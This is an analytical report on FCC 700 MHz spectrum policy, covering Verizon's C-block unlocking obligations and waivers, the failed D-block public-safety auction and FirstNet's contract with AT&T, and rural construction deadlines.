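Verizon also gave up any right to a fresh trial if the government went to court to enforce the order. Given the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on fines, a settlement with such a clause is harder to ignore than a fine.

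### Complaints from individual customers

No later dispute ended as well for the complainant. In the letter *Verizon's Blocking of Google Wallet*, Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick asked the FCC to investigate reports that Verizon was violating its license conditions by blocking the app, which was used to pay by phone. The 2012 decree dealt with tethering and did not address Wallet.

In September 2013, Jeff Jarvis, a journalist and professor, bought the LTE version of Google's Nexus 7 tablet and took it to a Verizon store. Staff said they could not activate it because its identification number was not in their system. Verizon's support account told him that the tablet was not part of the company's lineup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Verizon Answering to FCC Over Nexus 7 "Block"*. Jarvis complained to the FCC.

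Verizon answered that the manufacturer, Asus, had submitted the tablet for certification only in August, and that testing had then revealed a fault. It would not activate the device until the next version of Android, Tom's Hardware reported in *Verizon Won't Activate New Nexus 7 Until KitKat Update*, although the tablet worked on the network in the meantime. Two months after his first complaint, Jarvis filed another because Verizon had still not certified the tablet, according to MediaPost's *Verizon (Still) Refuses To Activate Nexus 7*. Verizon may have had a technical reason, but the episode showed that a carrier could keep a device off its network for months without formally refusing it.

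Edward Ryan, a lawyer, filed a formal complaint in July 2014. He used an app called FoxFi to connect his laptop to his Motorola phone and do billable work on his commute. After Verizon sent out a new version of Android, FoxFi stopped working, and some users who opened it saw a page selling Verizon's own tethering service, which Ryan said cost $20 a month. At that price, about 5,200 customers would pay Verizon $1.25 million in a year, the same amount Verizon had paid in 2012.

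The FCC investigated, supervised a long mediation, and then denied the complaint in *Edward Ryan v. Cellco Partnership d/b/a Verizon Wireless* (2019), almost five years after Ryan filed it. The agency found no evidence that Verizon had caused FoxFi to fail. Google had written the update, and FoxFi's makers reported that the app also failed on some AT&T phones. The decision looks reasonable on these facts.

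The FCC's reasoning nonetheless narrowed the duty. Verizon had secured a clause in the 2012 decree saying the settlement did not require it to design its phones to work with any particular application. The FCC now quoted that clause as a description of the rule itself, alongside a similar footnote in its 2007 order. A carrier could therefore distribute software that broke a rival's app, and a customer would have to prove that the carrier had influenced the software.

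Alex Nguyen, another Verizon customer, alleged a much longer list of violations involving 22 devices. Consumer complaints to the FCC are free, but a formal complaint cost $225 and required a great deal of paperwork, according to Techdirt's *FCC Forgets About, Then Dismisses, Complaint Detailing Verizon's Long History* (2019). The FCC rejected Nguyen's case in August 2019 because it rested mostly on news reports and blog posts instead of sworn witness statements. Nguyen replied that he had submitted his own bills, filings by Verizon and Samsung, and a sworn declaration from the head of a small carrier, according to Next TV's *FCC Denies Net Neutrality Complaint Against Verizon Wireless*.

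The rule shifts the burden of proof to the licensee only after the complainant makes a plausible initial case. Neither Ryan nor Nguyen did so, because Verizon, Google and the phone makers held most of the evidence they lacked. Outsiders started every dispute. The FCC investigated when somebody complained, but the record of these cases shows no routine checks by the agency.

### The 60-day lock and TracFone

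Verizon asked in February 2019 for permission to lock each new phone to its network for 60 days. It said thieves were using stolen identities to get phones on credit and reselling them, and that unlocked phones were worth more on the black market. By Verizon's figures, it lost almost 210,000 phones to fraud in 2018, up from about 155,000 in 2017, and the cost rose from about $115 million to $190 million.

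Verizon first argued that it needed no waiver because the rule protects "customers", and a buyer it had not yet confirmed as genuine might not be one. The FCC rejected this argument but granted a waiver in *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2019). After 60 days Verizon had to unlock a phone automatically, even if the customer still owed money on it. The only exception was for phones that Verizon had identified within the 60 days as fraudulently bought.

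Public Knowledge, a consumer group that usually defended the open-device rule, supported the waiver. T-Mobile opposed it, saying such a change required a full rulemaking. The Commerce Department's telecommunications office proposed a narrower waiver, under which Verizon might have to unlock a phone once the first payment cleared, or immediately for long-standing customers. The FCC thought this too complicated. It relied on Verizon's statement that only "a tiny fraction" of customers changed carriers within 60 days, so a short lock would rarely keep anyone from leaving.

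In 2021 Verizon bought TracFone, which resold service on other carriers' networks and had about 20 million prepaid customers. TracFone had locked each phone for a year. Because Verizon would serve these customers on C-block frequencies, the open-device rule would now cover their phones. Verizon warned the FCC during the merger review that people could buy heavily discounted phones and take them elsewhere. It still agreed to apply the 60-day limit on locking to TracFone phones activated on its network, and the FCC adopted Verizon's commitments on how to make the change as conditions of the purchase.

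In 2024 the FCC went further and proposed requiring all mobile carriers to unlock phones, with a 60-day period under discussion. Since 2007 the duty had applied to only one spectrum block, but it seemed about to extend to every carrier.

### The waiver of January 2026

Verizon applied for a second waiver in May 2025, this time of the entire ban on locks and of the TracFone commitment. The FCC's Wireless Telecommunications Bureau granted it on January 12, 2026, in *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2026). The bureau's chief signed this waiver and the 2019 one, so the commissioners never voted on either.

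Verizon estimated that it lost 784,703 devices to fraud in 2023, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In one scheme around New York, buyers activated 18,000 discounted iPhones on $30 plans, made one monthly payment and never used the service. Resellers later advertised the phones. Verizon also counted more than 46 robberies of its stores in the Washington area in twelve months, and said that criminals targeted its phones because they unlocked so soon. Seven state attorneys general and several police organizations supported Verizon's request.

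The 2023 figure is nearly four times the 2018 figure, but the two are not directly comparable. Verizon acquired TracFone between those years, gaining millions of customers who buy subsidized phones without a credit check. Verizon also could not lock phones at all when the 2018 losses occurred, but could lock them for 60 days by 2023. The FCC concluded that 60 days was too short, but the figures are also consistent with the view that locks do little to stop organized fraud.

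Verizon's best-known statistic, a rise in fraud of about 55 percent after TracFone shortened its lock from a year to 60 days, may overstate the fraud. The underlying analysis, which the Brattle consulting firm prepared and Verizon filed, counted iPhones that customers disconnected after making two payments or fewer. Those disconnections rose by 55.4 percent in 2023. Some of these people were surely traffickers, but others may have been ordinary customers who took a cheap phone and left. That costs Verizon its subsidy but is not necessarily fraud. Still, the timing suggests that the shorter lock caused much of the increase in disconnections.

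Opponents attacked the request from several directions.

| Opponents' argument | FCC's answer |
|---|---|
| AT&T and T-Mobile lock phones for much longer and also report high rates of fraud. | Verizon is the only national carrier that must unlock phones after 60 days. |
| Britain and Canada ban locked phones and have seen no meaningful rise in fraud. | The case concerned only Verizon's request. |
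| Verizon could block or disable stolen phones, or refuse to unlock suspicious ones. | Verizon already did some of this, and nobody showed that doing more would greatly reduce its losses. |
| Customers may disconnect early for innocent reasons, such as moving house. | Nobody explained why such reasons would become so much more common after the TracFone purchase. |

The FCC's last answer is persuasive, but its first two avoid the question. If locks prevent fraud, carriers with longer locks should lose fewer phones per customer than Verizon, and carriers in countries that ban locks should lose more. The FCC received objections relevant to both points, but it did not compare loss rates between carriers, and it set aside the foreign experience as beyond the scope of the case.

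The FCC also treated the TracFone losses as "special circumstances" that justified an exception, though Verizon had foreseen them and described them to the FCC before buying the company. Verizon had tightened TracFone's unlocking terms before the FCC granted the waiver, in response to losses from an iPhone promotion in late 2024 and early 2025. Some commenters said this violated the 2019 order. The FCC disagreed, mainly on the grounds that the losses had made the change necessary.

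Comcast, which sells mobile service under the Xfinity name, made the strongest case for a lock longer than 60 days. Because of its grace periods, a new customer's first payment is due 51 days after activation, which leaves Comcast nine days to tell a thief from a customer who is paying late. A few more billing cycles would solve this problem, and some commenters proposed a limit of 180 days.

The FCC refused to set an unlocking deadline for Verizon, which only had to follow the voluntary code of the carriers' trade group, CTIA. Under the code, a carrier unlocks a phone on a monthly billed plan at the customer's request once the customer has paid off the phone or completed the contract. It unlocks a prepaid phone within a year. Public Knowledge, which had supported the 2019 waiver, called the code vague and unenforced. The FCC replied that Verizon's customers needed no more protection than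 those of AT&T and T-Mobile, which follow the same code. AT&T unlocked its prepaid phones after six months, but the FCC noted that AT&T could change this policy at any time.

This removed much of the reasoning behind the first waiver. In 2019 the FCC could say that a lock would affect very few people, because few customers left within 60 days. It gave no such figure for locks that last until a phone is paid off. It said instead that customers could pay the balance early or buy an unlocked phone at full price. Both options are harder for people who depend on a discount or an installment plan.

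The FCC also wanted to end what it called regulatory asymmetries, since Verizon's main competitors had no such duty. In a statement released by the FCC (2026), Chairman Brendan Carr welcomed "a uniform industry standard". But the FCC had created the asymmetry on purpose in 2007, and bidders who disliked it could buy other frequencies. Any condition on a single license puts its holder at a disadvantage to someone, so an agency that treats that disadvantage as a reason for relief could waive nearly all such conditions.

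### Did Verizon receive a windfall?

Public Knowledge and others objected that relief would be unfair because Verizon had accepted the duty in return for cheaper spectrum. The FCC answered that Verizon would not receive a "windfall" because it had been under the rule for 18 years, longer than the initial term of any license sold in the 2008 auction. Those initial terms had all expired by February 17, 2019.

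The figure of 18 years is generous because it counts from 2007, when the FCC adopted the rule. Verizon received the licenses in November 2008, about 17 years before the waiver, and opened the network in December 2010, about 15 years before it. Both periods are still longer than the initial term, so the answer depends on whether the end of that term matters.

It matters only if bidders in 2008 expected the duty to last for one term. Suppose that the ban on locks costs the license holder $100 million a year and that bidders discount future costs at 8 percent a year. All amounts below are in 2008 dollars.

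| How long bidders expected the duty to last | Reduction in the winning bid | Cost the holder bore in 17 years | Discount left over after relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | $671 million | $912 million | None |
| Indefinitely | $1,250 million | $912 million | $338 million |

The first row assumes the FCC is right, in which case Verizon has complied for years longer than it needed to earn its discount. In the second row, at a discount rate of 8 percent, 27 percent of Verizon's discount, or $338 million, was for years in which it no longer has to comply. That share would be 20 percent at a rate of 10 percent and 44 percent at 5 percent. Converted to 2026 money at 8 percent, the $338 million becomes $1,250 million, the same as the original discount, because a duty with no end date costs as much from 2026 onward as it did from 2008 onward.

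The second row is closer to how the licenses work. The FCC's *Network access requirements for Block C* (2020) ties the duty to the block's licenses rather than to their initial term, provided the first auction met its reserve. A license holder can normally expect to renew, and a bid of $4.74 billion surely reflected more than ten years of use. If the 2008 bargain covered only the first term, Verizon's payment did too, yet Verizon kept the spectrum afterward without bidding again.

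The FCC had a better defense. Nobody in 2008 could have predicted the later growth in phone trafficking or the purchase of TracFone, so bidders would not have lowered their bids to allow for those costs, and relief from them would not be a windfall. This argument applies to some of the losses, but not to the ordinary cost of letting customers leave with their phones, which carriers understood well when they fought the rule. Verizon could also have allowed for the TracFone losses in its offer for the company.

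Bidders may also have expected the FCC to relent eventually. If so, they bid more at the auction and the windfall was smaller. The FCC produced no evidence about what they expected. To the extent that Verizon bid less because it expected the ban on locks to last, the public gave up part of the price and then lost the benefit. The amount is unknown, because the auction does not show how much the open-device rule lowered the price, and the ban on locks was only one part of that rule.

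### After the waiver

During the proceeding, an association of rural carriers warned that relief for Verizon would lead other companies to ask for the same. The FCC declined to consider this point. Thirty-nine days after the order, Appalachian Wireless, a small company in eastern Kentucky, petitioned for the same terms as Verizon, and nobody opposed it. The company leases C-block frequencies from Verizon and had to follow the open-device rule under the lease, as the FCC explained in *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Seeks Comment on Appalachian Wireless Petition for Waiver* (2026).

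The bureau agreed on June 5, in a further order titled *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2026). Freeing the company that owned the licenses but not its tenant would have been odd. But the two findings of special circumstances are somewhat at odds. Verizon had qualified partly because its size gave it the largest losses of any carrier under the rule, while Appalachian Wireless qualified partly because it was too small to absorb its losses. Almost any C-block operator could probably make one of these claims.

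Both waivers last until the FCC "decides on an appropriate industry-wide approach" to unlocking, so Verizon has little reason to hurry the decision. NCTA, the cable industry's association, asked for a rule requiring every carrier to unlock phones automatically after 180 days. EchoStar, Public Knowledge and the rural carriers also wanted a uniform rule. The FCC had not decided by June 2026, two years after its proposal.

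The waivers cover only the ban on locks. Verizon must still allow outside devices that meet its standards on its network and let customers run the applications they choose.

### What openness achieved

The rule's clearest effect was on how soon customers could take a phone to another carrier, because Verizon changed its policy each time its obligation changed.

| Period | Longest lock allowed on Verizon's phones | TracFone's phones |
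|---|---|---|
| Until June 2019 | None | One-year lock |
| June 2019 to the TracFone purchase in 2021 | 60 days | One-year lock |
| After the purchase, to January 2026 | 60 days | 60 days, after a transition |
| Phones activated from January 13, 2026 | Until paid off, or up to a year if prepaid | Up to a year |

TracFone is the best test of the rule's effect, because it locked phones for a year when it was free to choose and for 60 days once the rule applied to it. Verizon said it would adopt the looser industry code as soon as the waiver took effect. The spread of Android cannot explain these changes, since the phones and their software changed little over the period. Without the rule, Verizon would probably have locked its phones for about as long as its competitors did.

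The value of this freedom to customers is harder to establish. Verizon's customers could leave after 60 days with a phone they had not finished paying for, which AT&T's and T-Mobile's customers generally could not do. Small carriers told the FCC in 2019 that rural customers bought the newest phones from Verizon and used them on local networks with better coverage. But neither waiver order contains an estimate of how many people switched this way after the first 60 days. Verizon said the rule had forced it to cut back on discounted phones and withdraw from some sales channels. If so, some customers paid more because of the rule, though they would have preferred a cheaper locked phone.

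The rule did much less for applications, because Android made it easy to install outside software on any carrier's phones, whether or not the carrier held a C-block license. The rule mattered when Verizon interfered, as it did with the eleven tethering apps. Free Press noted in 2012 that customers of other carriers had no such protection.

The industry also appeared to be opening up voluntarily. In November 2007 Verizon announced an "any apps, any device" option for its existing network, to which the rule did not apply. Clearwire, a new wireless company, also promised an open network. When the FCC issued Verizon's licenses, its chairman cited this progress in *Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin*. The rule may have contributed, since Verizon made its announcement four months after the FCC adopted it and while Google was preparing to bid, but the timing does not prove that it did.

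The C-block conditions may also have delayed openness rules for other mobile spectrum. The FCC's first net neutrality regulations, written in December 2010, were lighter for mobile carriers than for wired internet providers. According to Clyburn (2012), in *Statement of Commissioner Mignon L. Clyburn*, one reason was that the agency expected Verizon's compliance with the C-block conditions to widen access to mobile applications. Verizon asked Google to hide the tethering apps four months after the FCC wrote the regulations.

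## The D block: a public-safety duty no bidder would buy

The auction that sold the C block also offered the D block, whose winner would have to build an emergency network for the whole country. The FCC hoped to fix communication problems that had hampered rescuers on September 11, 2001. Some radios did not work inside the World Trade Center, agencies used different frequencies, and too many people tried to talk on the same channels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Responder Network (FirstNet) Authority* (2026). Police and fire departments could not afford a modern network. Route Fifty's *Public safety network up in the air* put the cost at $6 billion to $7 billion and reported that most FCC commissioners would have preferred public funding. Congress had not provided it, so the FCC tried to get a bidder to build the network.

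### One network on two licenses

The D block was a single national license for 10 megahertz, next to another 10 megahertz that the FCC had reserved for public-safety broadband. The FCC had licensed the reserved frequencies to the Public Safety Spectrum Trust, a nonprofit whose officers came from associations of police chiefs, fire chiefs and emergency communications staff. The D-block winner would build one network on both licenses. The winner's customers could use the trust's frequencies when emergency crews did not need them, and in an emergency the crews would also get priority on the winner's frequencies.

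According to the FCC's *700 MHz Public/Private Partnership*, a set of slides for bidders, the D-block network had to cover 75 percent of the population by February 2013, 95 percent by February 2016 and 99.3 percent by February 2019. It also had to cover interstate highways and communities of more than 3,000 people. C-block licensees, by comparison, had ten years to reach 75 percent of the people in each part of their regions.

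The network had to be 99.7 percent reliable, as Urgent Communications' *FCC makes bold 700 MHz move* reported. The winner had to offer a handset that could also connect by satellite. The winner could not cut off service to emergency crews, whose equipment the trust would choose. Three separate companies would hold the license, own the equipment and operate the network, to keep it running through a bankruptcy.

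### Buying first and negotiating later

Bidders could read all of this in advance, but the winner and the trust would write some of the most expensive terms after the auction, in a network sharing agreement. The agreement had to set service fees and a detailed construction schedule (FCC 2007). The Congressional Research Service (2008) called it, in effect, the network's business plan.

The winner would receive its license only after the FCC approved the agreement. The FCC could settle the dispute if the two sides could not agree, but its approval was not guaranteed. Commissioner Michael Copps said he would rather let public safety keep its spectrum and look for money elsewhere than approve an agreement that did not fully protect first responders.

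A winner that pulled out would owe the usual default payment, which was any shortfall when the license was resold plus a percentage of either the original bid or the resale bid, whichever was lower. The FCC cut that percentage from 15 to 10 in November 2007. A company that bid $1,330 million and saw the license resell for $800 million would still owe the $530 million shortfall plus an $80 million penalty. Frontline Wireless, the most eager of the potential bidders, asked the FCC to penalize only companies that had negotiated in bad faith. The FCC's inspector general later found in Nilsson (2008), *D Block Investigation*, that the FCC would not say beforehand whether it would apply the penalty if talks failed.

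The default penalty weakened the winner's position in the talks. Suppose the license is worth V to a company before it takes on the public-safety duty, the company has bid b, and defaulting would cost it D. It will accept any demand that costs less than V − b + D. If V is $3,000 million, b is $1,330 million and D is $133 million, the limit is $1,803 million. At that limit the company loses $133 million, the same as if it defaulted. A lower bid would hardly help, because the trust could then demand almost everything the company had saved.

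This is the extreme case, in which the trust makes a final offer and nobody restrains it. The FCC had promised to monitor the talks and require good faith. That did little to reassure Frontline, because no rule limited what the trust could ask for in good faith, and Frontline expected the FCC to favor public safety in a dispute.

### One bid and a missing deposit

The FCC set a reserve price of $1.33 billion, or about $0.47 per MHz-pop, below the C block's $0.77. Qualcomm, which makes wireless chips, bid $472 million in the first days of the auction, and nobody else bid.

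Qualcomm's bid is weak evidence of what the license was worth. Dean Brenner, the company's head of government affairs, told the FCC's investigators that Qualcomm had bid partly to stay eligible to bid on other blocks and partly because it wanted somebody to use the spectrum. The company could have met the reserve by raising its own bid, as Google had done on the C block, but it chose not to, in part because it considered the build-out requirement too onerous.

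Frontline, which had championed the idea of a shared network, never bid. Its founders included Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, and Janice Obuchowski, who had run the Commerce Department's telecommunications office. Its backers included the venture capitalist John Doerr and Jim Barksdale, the former head of Netscape, according to Mark (2008), in *House Panel Bird-Dogging 700MHz Auction*. To take part, Frontline had to deposit $128.21 million by January 4, 2008, but it gave up on January 1 or 2. It then asked to add cheaper licenses in the A and B blocks to its application, but the FCC refused because the deadline for changes had passed, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Reconsideration* (2013).

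### The $50 million lease payment

After the auction, a story spread that Cyren Call, the public-safety trust's paid adviser, had scared Frontline's investors away by demanding $50 million a year for ten years for use of the trust's frequencies. Harold Feld published the story on his blog and asked the FCC to investigate. He later told investigators that his three sources had heard it second-hand.

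Kent Nilsson, the FCC's inspector general, issued his report on April 25, 2008, after his staff interviewed fourteen people: Feld, two FCC officials, three people from Frontline, two from the trust, three from Cyren Call, and one each from Verizon, Qualcomm and AT&T. The witnesses confirmed much of the story. Cyren Call gave the figure to Verizon on November 28, 2007 and to Frontline the next day, though some witnesses remembered $55 million. The money was meant to cover the trust's operating costs. Cyren Call had planned to print the figure in its guide for bidders, but FCC staff advised against it, partly because it might look like an official endorsement.

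Nilsson nevertheless concluded that the payment did not cause the failure. Both companies understood that it was open to negotiation. Verizon had almost decided not to bid before it heard the figure, and AT&T never heard it. The witnesses described a pile of other risks:

- Cyren Call counted up to 13 million people as possible public-safety users, while Frontline had planned for 3 million. All of them could push paying customers off the network in a crisis. Verizon's Don Brittingham called this "ruthless preemption".
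- Hundt said Cyren Call's chairman had told him that the network might cost $10 billion to $12 billion, which Hundt put at $5 billion to $7 billion more than a commercial network.
- No police or fire department had to subscribe.
- Cyren Call wanted to buy capacity from the winner at wholesale and resell it to those departments at a profit, so the winner would have no direct contact with its public-safety customers.
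- Money committed to the D block could not go toward other licenses, so a company whose talks failed might miss those as well.

The relative sizes of the costs support Nilsson's conclusion. Ten yearly payments of $50 million are worth about $340 million at a discount rate of 8 percent. That is a quarter of the reserve price, but only 5 to 7 percent of the extra construction cost that Hundt described. Nilsson relied on accounts from people who had reasons to blame someone else, and he left the FCC's own policy choices out of the inquiry. But Frontline and Verizon had little in common commercially, and both listed uncertainty about the negotiations among their main complaints.

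Harlin McEwen, the trust's chairman, gave a simpler explanation, that Frontline could not raise enough money. Frontline had publicly praised the trust's guide for bidders the day after hearing the $50 million figure. McEwen was probably right about the money, but investors had held back because of the risks Frontline's executives described.

### The reserve price or the duty

Public Knowledge, which had joined the call for an investigation, said terms set by the FCC and the public-safety community had left the auction "fatally flawed". In *FCC Needs to Reexamine Public Safety Spectrum*, McNeill (2008) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, blamed the failure on micromanagement and an unequal negotiation, since the FCC could fine the winner but not the trust. She wanted the agency to drop the sharing agreement and the reserve price. Representative Edward Markey, who chaired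 the House telecommunications subcommittee, had promised during the auction that if the sale failed he would review the reserve, the conditions and the structure of the trust. At a hearing that April, Verizon's general counsel, Steven Zipperstein, called the order of events "backward" and said the network would cost far more than the spectrum was worth.

The reserve price is the weakest of these explanations. Frontline had called it too high, but withdrew the complaint in December 2007, after the FCC waived a rule that had kept wholesale companies from claiming a small-business discount on the D block. Frontline still could not raise a deposit of about a tenth of the reserve price.

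At the C-block price, 20 megahertz of national spectrum would have been worth about $4.3 billion, even if the trust's half had been as useful to the winner as its own half. If Zipperstein was right about cost and the duty added $5 billion to $7 billion, the license was worth less than nothing. An ordinary spectrum auction cannot produce a price below zero. The FCC would have needed an auction like the one it later used for rural broadband subsidies, in which companies compete to do a job for the least public money. Removing the reserve price would mainly have attracted companies that expected to renegotiate the duty later.

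The cost estimate is shaky because it comes from a company that failed to bid and was repeating an adviser's figure. It also leaves out the fees police and fire departments would have paid for service. Those fees might have closed the gap, but nobody could forecast them without agreed rates or guaranteed customers. McNeill was therefore right about the negotiation, but dropping the sharing agreement would have helped only if the FCC had written its terms into the rules before the sale.

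The large carriers may also have been holding out for an easier duty, since the FCC had said it might reconsider the terms if the D block failed to sell. The interviews neither confirm nor rule this out.

### From a failed sale to FirstNet

On March 20, 2008, two days after the auction closed, the FCC put off a second sale. It soon reopened nearly every disputed term, inviting comments on coverage, fees, the negotiation process, regional licenses, and whether the trust's adviser should be allowed to resell service. That October, the FCC (2008) published a further notice on revising the partnership, but the new auction never took place.

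Congress ended the experiment in 2012, when the Middle Class Tax Relief and Job Creation Act gave the D block to public safety and created the First Responder Network Authority, or FirstNet, within the Commerce Department's telecommunications office. FirstNet received $7 billion from other spectrum auctions and a license for all 20 megahertz.

No company took on the D-block duty, but none got the frequencies without it either. Because the D block had no fallback auction, the government still had the spectrum when it found another way to use it. But the government committed $7 billion instead of collecting at least $1.33 billion, and AT&T didn't begin installing equipment until March 2018, five years after the deadline for the D-block winner to cover three quarters of the population.

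### What the 2017 contract changed

FirstNet asked for proposals in January 2016 and signed a 25-year contract with AT&T, the only competitive bidder, in March 2017. AT&T receives up to $6.5 billion from the government as it meets milestones, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FirstNet Authority's Oversight of User Eligibility* (2026). In return, it pays FirstNet around $18 billion over the life of the contract, according to *Lessons from deadly disasters*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favor of the program.

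| | D-block license, 2008 | AT&T contract, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays | At least $1.33 billion for the license, and possibly $50 million a year to the trust | About $18 billion over 25 years |
| Government pays | Nothing | Up to $6.5 billion |
| Spectrum for paying customers | 10 megahertz, plus spare capacity on the trust's 10 | Spare capacity on all 20 megahertz |
| Terms of emergency service | Winner and trust negotiate them after the sale | The contract sets them at signing |
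| Milestones | 75, 95 and 99.3 percent of the population after 4, 7 and 10 years | Coverage and numbers of connected devices, over about five years |
| Penalties | Default payment if talks fail; possible loss of renewal if coverage falls short | Unpaid milestones; daily damages for late work, up to about $87 million; up to $3 billion if too few devices connect |

The contract set a price for the duty, and AT&T knew most of the terms before it committed. The timing of the payments also favored the company. If AT&T paid the $18 billion in equal yearly amounts, the payments would have been worth about $7.7 billion at signing, at a discount rate of 8 percent. That is not much more than the $6.5 billion the company could earn, nearly all of it in the first seven years. FirstNet also reinvests its income in the network, so part of AT&T's money pays for improvements to a system AT&T runs.

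The second attempt succeeded partly because AT&T gave FirstNet access to existing infrastructure, which the Congressional Research Service values at $180 billion. Frontline would have started from nothing. But AT&T already had a national network in 2008 and did not bid on the D block, which suggests that the better terms mattered too. Because AT&T had no serious rival for the contract, it is impossible to tell whether the government paid too much.

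The contract also gave AT&T a reason to favor a broad definition of public safety, because it avoids penalties by connecting more public-safety devices. Frontline, by contrast, had feared that a broad definition would crowd out its paying customers.

### How the milestones moved

AT&T has met its formal milestones for the network. The FCC renewed FirstNet's spectrum license in May 2023 after finding that FirstNet had met its duties, and by December FirstNet had confirmed that the initial network was complete. About 31,000 agencies and organizations subscribed by late 2025. Their subscriptions are better evidence of the network's value than the milestones are, because they could have chosen competing services from Verizon and T-Mobile that also give emergency crews priority.

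FirstNet had loosened those milestones, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *FirstNet Authority Did Not Ensure the Nation's First Responders' Needs Were Continuing* (2024). The contract had required AT&T to reach its coverage targets in each state, but FirstNet changed this to a national total, so AT&T could collect a payment while some states lagged. For another payment, AT&T had to connect a set number of devices in every state. FirstNet knew the company was not on track and again substituted a national figure. Later it lowered the targets in states that were behind and let more kinds of connected equipment count, including alarm panels and environmental sensors.

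AT&T also missed a March 2021 deadline for its plan for new cell sites. The contract set damages of $238,233 for each day of delay. FirstNet waited 161 days and then extended the deadline by a year, giving up about $38.4 million in damages. In exchange it received a report on network performance, but it had no analysis showing the report was worth that much.

FirstNet replied that it had made "careful and calculated decisions" and that AT&T had delivered the network on schedule. It said the change to national coverage targets had only aligned the contract with the AT&T proposal it had accepted. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FirstNet Modified Contract to Help AT&T Meet Milestones, Says Report*, AT&T said that it had "met and exceeded contractual obligations". The auditors answered that AT&T would have missed three of the interim targets for connected devices under the original terms.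 FirstNet's explanation is a fair defense of the change to coverage targets, but it does not explain the other changes.

FirstNet officials said they did not declare a breach of contract because doing so would have left emergency crews without a network. In 2008, bidders had feared that the trust could make almost any demand once they had won. Ten years later, the supplier had the stronger position because the government had nobody else to finish the work. Clear terms and large penalties had made it possible to sell the duty, but FirstNet was reluctant to use the penalties.

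Later audits raised doubts about the numbers on which payments depend. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *FirstNet Authority's Lack of Contract Oversight for Device Connection Targets* found in June 2024 that FirstNet had no measurable standards for checking the connections that AT&T reported. The 2026 audit of user eligibility found about 96,000 records in one monthly report with agency names that were wrong, missing or not clearly linked to public safety, including one that appeared to belong to a church. AT&T and its contractor decide who is eligible, and FirstNet spent more than seven months checking 143 users without finishing. By then the government had paid $6.47 billion of the $6.5 billion. If ineligible users inflate the count, the government could also lose up to $243 million in penalties for the first two years in which they apply. The telecommunications office,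 which oversees FirstNet, accepted all eleven recommendations.

FirstNet refused to let the auditors see the eligibility records of 20 users but later let them observe a one-hour session. In an earlier investigation, the inspector general found that FirstNet officials had altered or withheld documents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FirstNet Authority Obstructed Audits, Punished Whistleblower, Says Inspector General*. FirstNet said those involved had left or received counseling.

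Evidence about the service itself is mixed. Mollenkamp's *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization* (2026) reported that Commerce Department auditors found the network was not sufficiently available during the 2023 Maui wildfires. But Maui's fire chief said his department was not using FirstNet devices at the time and has since begun to adopt them. In a 2024 alert, the auditors warned that coverage on FirstNet's own frequencies could be overstated because the contract accepts weaker signals than AT&T uses for its commercial service. FirstNet and AT&T objected that emergency crews also have priority on all of AT&T's other frequencies, according to Urgent Communications' *IG expresses concern about NPSBN Band 14 coverage*.

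### The deadline in February 2027

FirstNet's legal authority expires on February 22, 2027. In April 2026 the House passed a bill by voice vote that would extend it through fiscal 2037. The bill would also end FirstNet's independent status and require it to get the telecommunications office's approval for many decisions. The Fraternal Order of Police opposes this change in control, while the National League of Cities supports the bill. By November 12, 2026, the Senate had neither taken up the House bill nor introduced its own, though Senator Deb Fischer's office said she was working on one with the Commerce Committee's chairman.

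If Congress does nothing, the network will not shut down automatically, but the law names no other agency to supervise it. FirstNet's right to the frequencies is also in doubt, because the FCC renewed its license for ten years or until FirstNet's authority ends, whichever comes first. AT&T's contract runs until 2042.

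## Construction deadlines in the 700 MHz band

The coverage targets for the D block never took effect because nobody bought the license. The FCC also set construction deadlines for the other four blocks, which sold, and added new penalties for missing them. It reasoned that 700 MHz signals travel far enough to serve remote places, so the companies that bought the licenses should serve some of those places.

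### The 2007 requirements

| Blocks | What counts | After four years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and E | Land in the license area, except government land | 35 percent | 70 percent |
| C | People in each economic area of the region | 40 percent | 75 percent |

The deadlines fell on June 13, 2013 and June 13, 2019. Each C-block region contains several economic areas, and the FCC applied the targets to each area separately so that a licensee could not meet them by serving only the region's largest cities.

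A licensee that missed the first deadline lost two years of its ten-year term, so it had to reach the final target in eight years. The FCC could also fine it or take back some of the area it did not serve at that point.

At the final deadline, the FCC applied a rule called keep-what-you-use. A licensee that fell short kept the areas it served and automatically lost the rest. Other companies then had 30 days to apply for the lost areas. The original licensee could apply only after those 30 days, and only for areas nobody had claimed. A company that took over an area had one year to cover all of it. If it failed, it lost the area and could never apply for it again.

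### One rural license under both rules

Suppose a license covers 8,000 square miles and 100,000 people. Of these, 60,000 live in a town of 400 square miles, 25,000 live along a highway corridor of 1,600 square miles, and 15,000 live on 6,000 square miles of ranchland. Each tower covers 200 square miles, and the license holder builds first where the most people live.

| Target | Towers needed | Land covered | People covered |
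|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent of people | 2 | 5 percent | 60 percent |
| 75 percent of people | 7 | 18 percent | 76 percent |
| 35 percent of land | 14 | 35 percent | 87 percent |
| 70 percent of land | 28 | 70 percent | 94 percent |

Meeting the final land target takes 28 towers, four times as many as meeting the final population target. The first seven towers reach almost 11,000 people each, and the other 21 reach fewer than 900 each.

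If the company stopped at seven towers under the land rule, it would keep 1,400 square miles and lose 6,600, which it might accept. If each of the 21 extra towers would lose $300,000 over its life, complying would cost $6.3 million. The company would build them only if the value of the land it would otherwise lose, plus any fine, exceeded that amount. Keep-what-you-use therefore gives a company little reason to build where the land has little commercial value, although it frees the frequencies for someone else.

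### What the B-block price showed

The FCC used the auction as a final check on the land rule. If bids on the B block fell short of the reserve price, the FCC would offer the licenses again with population targets instead. Bidders won 728 of the 734 licenses, and their bids totaled far more than the reserve price. In 2013 the FCC cited this result as evidence that the land rule was reasonable.

The auction showed that companies wanted the licenses, but it is weak evidence that they intended to cover 70 percent of the land. The reserve applied to the block as a whole, so high bids for city licenses could meet it even if nobody thought the rural targets practical. A bidder that planned to give up its unserved land, or expected a waiver, also had little reason to bid less.

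### The licensees' objections

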